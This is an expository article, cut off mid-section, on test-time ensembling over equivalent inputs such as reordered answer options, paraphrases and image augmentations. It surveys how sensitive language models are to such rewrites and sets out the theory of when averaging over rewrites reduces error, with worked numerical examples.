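# Test-Time Ensembling over Equivalent Inputs, and Its Limits

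## Why equivalent inputs get different answers, and the basic remedy

Machine-learning models often answer differently when only the form of the input changes. Test-time ensembling over equivalent inputs is a way to get a steadier answer without changing the model. The user writes one input in several versions that share the same correct answer, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs or takes a vote. The practice first became common in image recognition, where researchers call it test-time augmentation, but it also applies to language models and to robots that follow written instructions.

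Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar and (D) electrical, and the model correctly answered A. They then rotated the options so that heat moved to B, then C, then D, with a different wrong option at A each time. The model still answered A every time, so it was right for one of the four orderings and wrong for the other three.

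Each reordered question is a *rewrite* of the original, a version meant to keep the same correct answer. Paraphrases and mirrored photographs are rewrites too. A model is *invariant* to a set of rewrites if replacing the input with any of them never changes its output. Few models are exactly invariant, so experimenters measure *consistency*, the extent to which the answers to different rewrites agree. A common measure is the *flip rate*, the share of inputs on which the model's answer changes between rewrites. The radiator question counts as a flip even though the model answered A each time, because A stood for a different option each time. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct.

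A system can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. For example, a program could use the answer key to always pick the wrong option that comes first alphabetically. Reordering the options wouldn't change its answer, so its flip rate and accuracy would both be zero. A vote over any number of orderings would return the same wrong option.

Consistency also depends on which rewrites one tries. A model that always answers A is consistent under paraphrase if the options stay in the same order, but rotating them changes which option it picks on every question. Something like this probably happens in practice. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 language models on six four-option benchmarks. Four of the weakest models, from three unrelated families, had the same accuracy to two decimal places on each benchmark,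 always near one in four. Models that all chose the same position every time would produce this pattern.

High accuracy forces consistency, although a consistent model can still be inaccurate. If a test has K options per question and the model answers each question in all K rotations, every question that flips yields at least one wrong answer. As Ok and colleagues point out, the flip rate can therefore be at most K(1 − A), where A is the accuracy over all the rotations. On a four-option test, a model with 98% accuracy can flip on at most 8% of questions, while at 75% accuracy or below the formula imposes no limit.

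Their experiments show the gap on real models. One method they tested asks each question with the options in a given order and again in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

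### The procedure

The basic method has four steps.

1. Generate rewrites of the input, for example the four rotations of a four-option question.
2. Query the model once on each.
3. Map the answers back to the terms of the original input. If heat stands at C in the second rewrite, an answer of C there counts for heat. A steering command computed from a mirrored camera image needs its left and right exchanged. A label such as "dog" needs no change.
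4. Combine the mapped answers into one.

Test-time ensembling works on a *black-box model*, one that a user can query but whose weights the user cannot see or change. Some of these models return only an answer, so the user can only take a vote among the answers. If a model also returns the probability of each option, the user can average those probabilities.

On the radiator question, a vote over the four orderings ends in a four-way tie, but averaging the probabilities picks heat. In the three orderings that the model got wrong, heat still received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, against 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for whichever option stood at A. Heat therefore averages 0.40 over those three orderings. Each rival scored high in only one of them and close to zero in the other two, so even light, the strongest rival, averages about 0.23. Heat also led in the original order, so it has the highest average over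 all four. The model consistently favored heat, but it also favored whichever option stood at A.

The best-known early use of the method is in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper), which made deep neural networks the standard tool for image recognition. Krizhevsky et al. cut five patches from each test image, one from each corner and one from the centre, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the network's class probabilities over all ten. Averaging reduced the error rate of the network's first guess from 39.0% to 37.5%. The ten patches were only a convenient sample of the possible equivalent inputs, whereas averaging over every ordering of a question's options ensures that the combined answer doesn't depend on the order.

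### What makes an answer move

The design of most models doesn't guarantee the same answer to equivalent inputs. A language model reads its input as a sequence, so moving an option changes what comes before and after it. Models built for choosing between options have the same weakness. *Maya a1* (2026) examines Laya, a small model that reads a question and all its options in one pass and scores each option at a marker placed beside it. Reordering the options alone changed Laya's answer on 25.8% of 951 questions with three, five or twelve options.

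A model's answer flips mostly on questions where the model was undecided. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) scored options one at a time with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on two sets of questions with twenty options each. The top three options together held 99.9% of the probability on 83% of the questions in one set and 93% in the other. When a different order changed the answer, the answer mostly switched among these top options. Adding options made the model less certain, and its answers flipped more often as its uncertainty grew.

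Ok and colleagues found the same on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They measured the gap between the two most probable options in the original order. Between a randomly chosen question that flips and a randomly chosen one that does not, the one that flips has the narrower gap about 85% of the time.

An answer changes easily when the model is nearly tied between options, and the model's preference for certain letters or positions explains which option it changes to. In the same experiments, the changing answers leaned towards the letters that each model favoured in general. Yet dividing out a model's average letter preference barely changed the flip rate and mainly spread the changing answers more evenly over the letters, so one average correction does not settle individual questions. The evidence is correlational, and Ok and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty inside the model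 causes the flips.

### How sensitive current models are

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changes strong models' answers far less often than weak models' answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the five options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from the frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 25% to 30% of answers from two small models trained to imitate a larger one. Some of those changes may be chance, since a model that samples its output at random can answer differently when the same question is repeated. Ku also tested three versions of the instructions, ranging from none to a detailed expert persona, and found no significant difference in any model's accuracy on 1,037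 questions.

The widest survey of other changes is that of Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in fifteen ways, which fall into four groups:

- word-level changes such as typos, split words and stray spaces;
- padding, which puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text;
- augmentation, which adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase;
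- paraphrase.

Option order was not among them. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and how many points it lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
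| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models, both since superseded, are no more robust to word-level damage than the open ones. The damage is heavy, though, since at the default setting each word has a 50% chance of being picked for a typo. Paraphrasing barely lowers accuracy, and for the two Llama 3.1 models all three kinds of paraphrase raised it. GPT-5 is the exception, but the size of its loss is uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They suggest that paraphrases written by a language model (theirs came from GPT-4o) may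 make questions easier by standardising the wording.

Reasoning step by step helped only a little. On three of the word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned first.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Many evaluations take whichever option string the model rates most probable, or search the output for an answer in a fixed format. A model that words a correct answer differently then gets no credit, and its wording depends on the prompt. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each, and compared this rigid scoring with that of a second language model, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation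 of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the judge. The two methods agreed on a mathematics benchmark with a carefully written answer parser, which supports their explanation.

The objection probably applies to part of the *Brittlebench* figures, because its scoring reads only the letter that a model puts inside an answer tag. Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks around the text. Random guessing among four or five options would score at least 20%, so many of the outputs probably contained no answer that the parser could find. Such formatting errors still matter to anyone who relies on the format, but they are different from choosing another option.

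Hua and colleagues' own data, however, are consistent with some real sensitivity. Human annotators judged one model's answers to fifty questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. The verdict, right or wrong, changed at least once across the templates on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A benchmark average can stay the same when some answers become right and others become wrong, so these changes matter more to someone who wants an answer to a single question than to someone ranking models.

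Other results on paraphrase are mixed. Lunardi and colleagues tested their 34 models on five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and found that the models' ranking held fairly well but their accuracy declined significantly. They read the answer from the single most probable token, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues distrust, and most of their models are small by current standards. By contrast, in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of equivalently worded moral dilemmas. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten of the pairs, but ten pairs are too few to distinguish a flip rate of 2% from one of 20%.

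Differences in question difficulty may explain much of the disagreement between studies. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the paraphrase, the number of worked examples, added noise and the randomness of decoding. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 outputs agreed. Across all model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

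Outputs agreed well above the arithmetic limit described above. On IMDB, a task of classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the models were 95% to 97% accurate. At 97%, errors spread as widely as possible over 24 configurations could still break the agreement on 72% of the questions. In fact, all 24 outputs agreed on 81% to 94% of them, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated on the same few questions.

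Romanou and colleagues write that robustness cannot be inferred from mean performance alone. This is mostly compatible with the correlation between accuracy and robustness that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report. Their tasks vary widely in difficulty, with average accuracy ranging from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and most of the correlation probably comes from that spread. Their results also show that accuracy predicts robustness much less well across models on a single task. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were equally accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger gave 24 matching outputs on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

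The two papers also measure different things. *Brittlebench* scores each answer 1 or 0 and splits the variance of those scores into a part from some questions being harder than others and a part from the same question being right under one wording and wrong under another. Its brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. That share is about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The total is A(1 − A), where A is accuracy, so it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A very accurate model can therefore have a high brittleness score even if rewording affects few questions. For example, a model that is always right on 96% of questions and right half the time on the other 4% is 98% accurate. Rewording changes whether it is right on only one question in 25, but accounts for half of its variance.

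If a model chooses the same option on every rewrite of a question, any vote or average over those rewrites returns that option. The flip rate therefore limits how far a test-time ensemble can raise or lower accuracy compared with any single rewrite. For Ku's frontier models on the law school test, combining the original and shuffled orders could have changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points, and by at most half a point for the steadiest model. The small models changed more than a quarter of their answers, so combining could have raised or lowered their accuracy by far more.

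## What averaging over equivalent inputs guarantees

Several groups of researchers have worked out when averaging over rewrites is certain to help. Their strongest results concern numerical outputs, such as the probability a model assigns to an option. Those results compare the average with a rewrite picked at random, which may do much worse than the user's original input.

### The orbit average

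Most of the proofs assume that the rewrites come from a *group*, which is a set of reversible transformations that includes the one that changes nothing and in which applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one from the set. The 24 orderings of four answer options form a group, and so do the four rotations of the radiator question. Mirroring a photograph and leaving it alone form a group of two. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions that the group can produce from it.

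The *orbit average* of a model f at an input x is the mean of its outputs over the whole group:

a(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx)

G is the group, |G| is the number of transformations in it, gx is the result of applying the transformation g to x, and the sum runs over every g in G. For an infinite group, such as rotations by any angle, a uniformly weighted integral replaces the sum. If transforming the input also changes the correct output, f(gx) stands for the output after the user has mapped it back.

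The orbit average is exactly invariant. If the user starts from another version of the input, hx, the formula adds up the outputs on ghx. As g runs through the group, gh also reaches each transformation exactly once, so the sum contains the same outputs in a different order.

Suppose the correct output is 1, and a model returns 0.9 on the original input and 0.5 on each of three rewrites. The orbit average, a(x), is 0.6 whichever of the four inputs we start from. The remainder, r(x) = f(x) − a(x), is +0.3 on the original and −0.1 on each rewrite. The remainders sum to zero, as they do on every orbit.

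Any model therefore splits into an invariant part and a remainder that averages to zero over each orbit. Averaging keeps the invariant part and removes the remainder. Averaging a second time changes nothing because the first average is already invariant, which makes averaging a projection.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) showed in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that the orbit average and the remainder are also orthogonal if the input distribution is invariant, meaning that every version of an input is equally likely. Orthogonal here means that the product of the remainder and any invariant function is zero on average. This holds because an invariant function has a single value on each orbit, and the remainder averages to zero there. The orbit average is therefore the closest invariant function to the original model in mean squared distance.

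The same construction works for a language model that can't be retrained. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) uses the model's response to each rewrite to score every possible answer, then averages each answer's scores across the rewrites. The scores could be probabilities, or the share of sampled responses that chose each answer. The averaged scores no longer depend on how the question is written, but they can still differ between answers, so the ensemble can still choose one.

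Computing the full average is often impossible. Tahmasebi and Weber give the example of a graph with 20 nodes, which has about 2 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. In such cases, users average over a random sample of the orbit, so the result is only approximately invariant.

### How much squared error averaging removes

Take one orbit and suppose that the correct output y is the same for every version in it. The error on any version is f − y, which equals (a − y) + r. Its square is

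(a − y)² + 2(a − y)r + r².

Now average this over the orbit. The quantity a − y is the same for every version and r averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

mean of (f − y)² = (a − y)² + mean of r².

In the example, the squared errors of the four outputs are 0.01, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.19. The orbit average is off by 0.4, so its squared error is 0.16. The squared remainders are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and their mean of 0.03 is the difference between 0.19 and 0.16. The 0.4 is the *shared bias*, the error common to all the versions, which averaging does not remove.

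Elesedy and Zaidi turn this into a result about *risk*, the expected error on new inputs. If the input distribution is invariant, an average over inputs gives every version in an orbit equal weight, so the calculation for one orbit carries over to all of them:

risk of f − risk of a = expected value of r(X)²,

where X is a random input. Random noise in the correct outputs doesn't matter as long as it averages to zero and is independent of the input, because it adds the same amount to both risks. The result also assumes nothing about how anyone built or trained the model. Under these conditions averaging always lowers the squared error, unless the model is already invariant on practically every input it meets.

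Paraphrases don't form a group, because paraphrasing a text has no fixed set of reversible steps. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, gives a version of the identity that doesn't need one. For any set of transformations that keep the correct output, and any non-negative weights that add up to 1, the squared error of the weighted average equals the weighted mean of the individual squared errors minus a term that Kimura calls ambiguity. That term is the weighted mean squared distance between the individual outputs and their average. (Kimura's final proposition prints a plus sign in front of it, but the derivation has the minus.)

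Kimura also proves that if the errors on m transformed inputs average to zero and are uncorrelated, the ensemble's expected squared error is 1/m of the members' average expected squared error. Ten rewrites would then reduce it by 90%. Such a large reduction is unlikely in practice, because all the outputs come from one model, and if it can't handle a question, it will get most wordings of it wrong. Kimura expects the correlations to be very high, and points out that this also makes it hard to calculate the best weights for the members.

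Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, reach the same result from statistics. When the data are invariant, the orbit average is the expected output given the orbit that an input belongs to, without knowing which version turned up. Two facts follow from this:

- The model and its orbit average have the same mean output over all inputs.
- The variance of the model's output equals the variance of the orbit average plus the average variance within orbits, so averaging can only reduce it.

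This resembles the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which shows that averaging over irrelevant details of the data can improve an estimate. The first fact also implies that averaging cannot correct a model's overall bias. If a model's outputs are 0.1 too high on average across all inputs, so are its orbit averages.

### Other measures of error

A similar guarantee holds for every *convex* loss. A loss, or measure of error, is convex if its graph, drawn against the model's output, never rises above the straight line segment joining any two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average is then never larger than the average of the losses. Squared error is convex, and so is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 are probabilities of the correct answer, their mean log loss is 0.546, while the log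 loss of their average, 0.6, is 0.511.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) proves this for convex losses, comparing the orbit average with the same model scored on every version of each input. It also shows that, if the data are invariant, the averaged model's measured error varies less between test sets.

The guarantee does not cover the error rate, because the error on an answer is not a convex function of the predicted probabilities. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the error drops from 1 to 0 in a single step when the correct answer becomes the most probable one.

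For example, suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the model gives yes a probability of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three rewrites of the question. It is right on two of the three. The average probability is 0.43, so the ensemble answers no. Averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.38 to 0.32 and the mean log loss from 1.11 to 0.84, but it raises the error rate on this question from 33% to 100%.

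A majority vote would have answered that question correctly, but it fails whenever the model is right on only one rewrite in three. In that case, picking one rewrite at random would give a correct answer a third of the time. Still, a vote can only be wrong if at least half of its members are wrong, so its error rate over many questions is at most twice the average error rate of its members.

Lyle and colleagues' second set of results does apply to error rates, but only through upper bounds. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the true error of a network drawn at random from some distribution. The bound depends on the network's training error and on how far training has moved that distribution from one fixed in advance. Different networks can have the same orbit average, so averaging merges some of them and cannot increase that distance. The bound therefore tightens or stays the same. Averaging over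 a random sample of rewrites also cannot increase the distance.

Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that a lower upper bound on the error doesn't imply a lower error, and their bounds can be loose. On a task of recognising household objects from lists of 3D points, a network that depended on the order of the points had a test error of 65% and a bound of 175%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%. A network built to ignore the order had a test error of 24.5% and a bound of 53%. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging at test time even for models already trained on rewrites. This advice is well supported for convex losses but much less so for the error rate.

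Averaging can also fail when the output is a direction. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, Karim and Chlon (2026) study models that predict what happens after a robot carries out a series of commands. Each prediction is an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space. Its score is the cosine of the angle between it and the correct arrow, so 1 is perfect and −1 is the exact opposite.

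They give a counterexample in two dimensions. The correct arrow points right. One prediction also points right and scores 1. The other two point almost left, one slightly up and one slightly down, and score −0.9 each. The upward and downward parts cancel, so the mean is a short arrow pointing exactly left. Rescaled to length 1, it scores −1, worse than all three predictions.

The harm comes from stretching the short arrow back to full length, not from Jensen's inequality. Before stretching, its product with the correct arrow is −0.27, exactly the average of the three scores. Two predictions that point in opposite directions are worse, because their mean has no direction.

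### A random rewrite or the original input

The squared-error identity and Jensen's inequality both compare the ensemble with a randomly chosen member of the orbit. In the example with outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the ensemble has a squared error of 0.16, while a random member has 0.19 on average. The original input alone has a squared error of 0.01. Averaging therefore gives a user who would have submitted only the original sixteen times the squared error, even though the rewrites meet all the conditions.

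Kimura's theorem bounds the ensemble's error by the model's average error over the transformed inputs, not by its error on the untransformed input. The paper's introduction makes this easy to miss because it compares the ensemble with "the average error of an original model".

An invariant input distribution closes the gap on average. If all four versions are equally common, the "original" is itself a random member of the orbit. The model's expected squared error on that orbit is then 0.19, and averaging reduces it to 0.16. Averaging still increases the error for users who submit the version that scores 0.9, but the total decrease for users who submit the other versions is larger.

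The guarantee also doesn't imply that every additional rewrite helps. In the example, dropping one of the three outputs of 0.5 raises the average to 0.63 and lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.13. Kimura derives a general condition under which removing a transformation reduces the error, and argues that transformations with highly correlated errors are largely redundant.

### When some versions are more common than others

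The writer of a multiple-choice test can make the input distribution invariant by shuffling the options. In other settings, the distribution often isn't invariant. Most photographs are upright, for example, and people probably don't phrase their questions the way a paraphrasing program does.

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) devised a test of the assumption. They apply a random transformation from the group to half of the examples in a dataset and train a classifier to pick out the transformed ones. If the distribution is invariant, no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples.

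They found that standard benchmarks were far from invariant:

- On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the classifier recognised rotated examples with 98.3% accuracy.
- On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects, its accuracy was over 90%.
- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reached 86.9% for quarter turns. The maximum is 87.5%, because one in four random turns leaves the image as it was.
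- On crystal structures written out as text for a language model, it distinguished the original order of the atoms from a shuffled order with 95% accuracy.

A classifier's success shows only that the theorem's guarantee for the original inputs doesn't apply to these datasets, not that averaging would do harm on them.

Averaging can do harm even when every version of the input has the same correct answer. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the correct output is x₁, and a rewrite reverses the sign of x₂. In the data, x₂ is almost always equal to x₁, so a model that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ is almost always right. When x₂ = x₁, the model returns 5x₁ on the rewritten input, and the average is 3x₁, three times the correct value. The model's two errors, 2x₁ and −2x₂, cancel on the original input, but averaging removes only the second.

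Lawrence and colleagues prove that this can happen in ordinary linear regression with more training examples than inputs. For two inputs with equal variance and correlation ρ, their formulas imply that averaging at test time multiplies the model's expected error, apart from noise, by 1/(2(1 − ρ²)). If the inputs are uncorrelated, averaging halves the error. At a correlation of about 0.71 it makes no difference, and at 0.99 it makes the error about 25 times as large.

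Training on the rewrites, by contrast, always lowers the expected error in this setting, because the training data then includes inputs where x₂ has the wrong sign and the model learns to ignore x₂. The proof covers only linear models, but a neural network could learn to rely on the same kind of coincidence in its training data.

If the distribution is only approximately invariant, averaging still reduces variance but adds some bias. Chen and colleagues show that which effect is larger depends on how much the outputs vary within orbits and how far the transformed data lie from the original data. Averaging helps overall when the outputs vary a lot and the distributions are close.

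An invariant model also cannot use information that only some of the versions contain. Karim and Chlon prove that if a model must give the same prediction for every version of a situation, its log loss cannot be lower than that of the best model given only the least informative version. For this reason they chose not to treat two cameras filming the same robot as interchangeable. The model ranked the correct future image 6.6th on average among the candidates with one camera and 23.3rd with the other. This problem does not arise when the versions are reorderings of a question's options, because every ordering contains the same information.

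### When there is little for averaging to remove

Even when every condition holds, averaging can achieve very little, because it reduces squared error only by the variance of the model's outputs across equivalent inputs. If a model gives the same wrong output on every version, averaging does not reduce its error.

Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain exactly for linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. With n training examples and noise of variance σ², the expected gain is σ²k/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1. The constant k is the number of independent ways a linear model can depart from invariance.

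With ten inputs and 111 examples, n − d − 1 is 100, and the fitted model's expected error beyond the noise is 0.1σ² without averaging. If the group only reverses the sign of one input, an invariant model must give that input a weight of zero. This is one constraint, so k is 1 and averaging removes a tenth of this excess error. If the group contains all reorderings of the ten inputs, an invariant model must weight them equally, so k is 9 and averaging removes nine tenths. With ten times as much data, the reduction in error is roughly a tenth as large, because the model has already learned most of the invariance from the examples.

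The remainder can also be small for reasons other than more data. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, studied kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training example. Their inputs are signals of d pixels arranged in a circle, and the correct output stays the same when the whole signal shifts around the circle. The signals are uniformly distributed over a sphere or the corners of a cube, so these shifts don't change the input distribution either.

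They show that when d is large, a standard kernel method learns a target in stages. For instance, with many more than d² examples but far fewer than d³, it learns the part of the target that polynomials of degree 2 can express, and almost nothing of the rest. Shifting a signal doesn't change the degree of a polynomial, so the learned part is already almost invariant, and averaging over all the shifts has hardly any remainder to remove. Nearly all the error is shared bias from the unlearned part of the target, and averaging leaves that bias in place.

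Building the invariance into the method greatly reduces the number of examples it needs. Mei and colleagues replace the similarity between two signals with its average over all shifts of one of them. For signals of length d, the method can then learn the same polynomials from about 1/d as many examples, or polynomials of one degree higher from the same number. In a simulation with 30 pixels and a target of degree 3, the standard method's error fell once it had on the order of 30³ = 27,000 examples, while the invariant method needed on the order of 30² = 900.

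Training the standard method on every shifted copy of every example produces exactly the same predictor as the invariant method, a result that Mei and colleagues take from earlier work. Averaging over the shifts during training therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of d, while averaging after training gives almost no benefit. They also tested both methods on MNIST digits, shifting each image by a random amount to make the data invariant. The invariant method again reached the same error with far fewer examples.

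These results are about kernel methods in the limit of many pixels, and a large neural network need not behave the same way. The flip rates of language models show that many of them do have a remainder, though it is small in the strongest models.

Training on rewrites can also leave a model's outputs varying between equivalent versions of unfamiliar inputs. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on images in all four 90-degree rotations, using either the MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. After training, the outputs varied little between rotations of new images from the same set. But as the outputs of the network trained on digits became more consistent across rotations of digits, they varied increasingly across rotations of clothes. Averaging the outputs over the four rotations would have reduced that variation to zero.

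## Making rewrites that keep the right answer

Averaging over rewrites makes sense only if they all have the same correct answer as the original. With *exact* rewrites, such as reordered options, this follows from the definition of the task. *Approximate* rewrites, such as paraphrases, usually keep the correct answer, but they sometimes accidentally change the meaning or the answer, which is called *drift*.

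### Exact rewrites

An exact rewrite changes something that is arbitrary in the task, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The user can reorder the options and then translate the chosen letter back to the original order. Tahmasebi and Weber gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, 500 science questions in 16 orderings each. A vote across the orderings was right on 94.6% of the questions when they translated the letters back, but on only 24.4%, about the same as guessing, when they didn't.

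Reordering the options fails when one option refers to others. "Both A and B" can refer to different options after a shuffle, and "none of the above" makes no sense when it is listed first.

The order of the premises in a logic puzzle is also arbitrary if each premise is true on its own. Tahmasebi and Weber used puzzles that compare people's heights, and also replaced statements like "Ann is taller than Bo" with "Bo is shorter than Ann". A puzzle about 11 people has ten such comparisons, which gives 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, exact rewrites. But in a story, order often matters. If Ann has eight coins, gives away half and then finds four, she ends with eight, but if she finds the four first, she ends with six.

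A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. The node numbers are only names, so renumbering the nodes doesn't change how many edges there are. But if the question is whether an edge joins nodes 3 and 7, the user must also change those numbers to match the new numbering.

Renaming the variables in a program leaves its result unchanged as long as each new name is not already in use. For example, a program that adds "price" and "tax" computes something else if both are renamed "x". Renaming can also change the answer if the question is about the names themselves.

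A set of transformations can be a group and still change the correct answer. Quarter turns of an image form a group, but a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9. A digit classifier averaged over all four rotations must therefore give the same answer for a 6 and for the 9 it becomes when turned upside down, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

### Approximate rewrites

The table lists common approximate rewrites, with a case where each one fails. The crop and colour-change examples come from *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (Miao, Rainforth and colleagues, 2023).

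| Rewrite | Why the answer usually survives | A case where it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | The new wording states the same facts | The paraphrase drops a condition |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Good translations keep the meaning | The translation garbles a name |
| Typos | The words remain recognisable | "Not" becomes "now" |
| Crop | The main object stays in the picture | Only grass remains of a photo of cattle |
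| Colour change | A leaf can be yellow or green | A lemon turns into a lime |

A rewrite can drift from the original question in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a shop sells pens at $2 each, with 10% off orders of more than ten, and the question is what twelve pens cost. The answer is $21.60. A paraphrase that leaves out the discount is just as clear, but its answer is $24.

The usual precaution is to make only small changes. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, rotated images by at most 3 degrees and changed their brightness and contrast by at most 5%. They gave each word a 5% chance of a typo, with at most ten typos per question. They told the model that wrote the paraphrases to keep the answer options, formatting requirements and references to images.

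Some kinds of edit are more likely than others to change a text's meaning. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 make five kinds of edit to short passages. Human annotators accepted between 64% and 92% of the paraphrases, depending on the model and the kind of edit. Most of the rejected paraphrases had broken the editing instructions or sounded unnatural. When the models swapped synonyms, about 7% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 13% of DeepSeek-V3's changed the meaning, based on the published error rates. For the other edits (changing prepositions, switching between active and passive, making the text formal, and converting it to African American English), the figure was 4% or less. The true rates may be higher, because each rejected paraphrase received only one error label and broken instructions took precedence over changed meaning.

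### Why paraphrases do not form a group

The proof that an orbit average is invariant requires the transformations to form a group. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort, 2022) points out that many useful sets of transformations do not form a group, and that averaging over them is only approximately invariant.

For example, suppose we average a model's outputs over rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The average covers tilts from −30 to 30 degrees for an upright photo, but −10 to 50 degrees if the same photo is submitted with a 20-degree tilt. The two ranges share 40 of their 60 degrees, so if the outputs are probabilities, the averages can differ by up to a third.

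Paraphrasing has the same problem. A program might turn "Where did Einstein die?" into "What was the place of Einstein's death?" but never produce the first question from the second. If two users each start from a different one of these wordings, they draw from different sets of paraphrases, and their ensembles can disagree no matter how many paraphrases they draw.

To write this down, let K(x′|x) be the probability that the paraphraser writes x′ when given x. The ensemble then estimates

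a_K(x) = Σ K(x′|x) f(x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output on x′ and the sum runs over all possible texts. Drawing more paraphrases brings the ensemble closer to a_K(x), but not to the average for another starting text. The two averages are sure to be equal for every model only if both starting texts lead to the same distribution of paraphrases. A uniform draw from a group meets this condition, because every version in the orbit is equally likely wherever the user starts.

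Drift enters through the paraphrases whose correct answer differs from the original's. If ε is their total probability, the average splits into two parts:

a_K(x) = (1 − ε) × (mean output on faithful paraphrases) + ε × (mean output on drifted ones).

Suppose a third of the paraphrases of the pen question leave out the discount. The model answers $21.60 on 70% of the faithful paraphrases and $24 on the rest, and it always answers $24 when the discount is missing. The correct answer to the original question, $21.60, then receives 0.7 × 2/3, or 47%, of the votes, and $24 receives 53%. With enough paraphrases, a vote will almost certainly be wrong, even though the model makes no mistake on the paraphrases that leave out the discount, since $24 is correct without it.

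Drift is most harmful when the drifted paraphrases all lead to the same wrong answer. If each had led to a different wrong answer, $21.60 would still have won.

### Paraphrases compared with exact rewrites

Tahmasebi and Weber compared the two kinds of rewrite on the same graphs. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and Phi-4-mini, a small model from a different family, reworded each graph's description 24 times without changing the question. To detect drift, they used another model call to extract the list of edges from each rewording, and kept only the rewordings whose list matched the original exactly.

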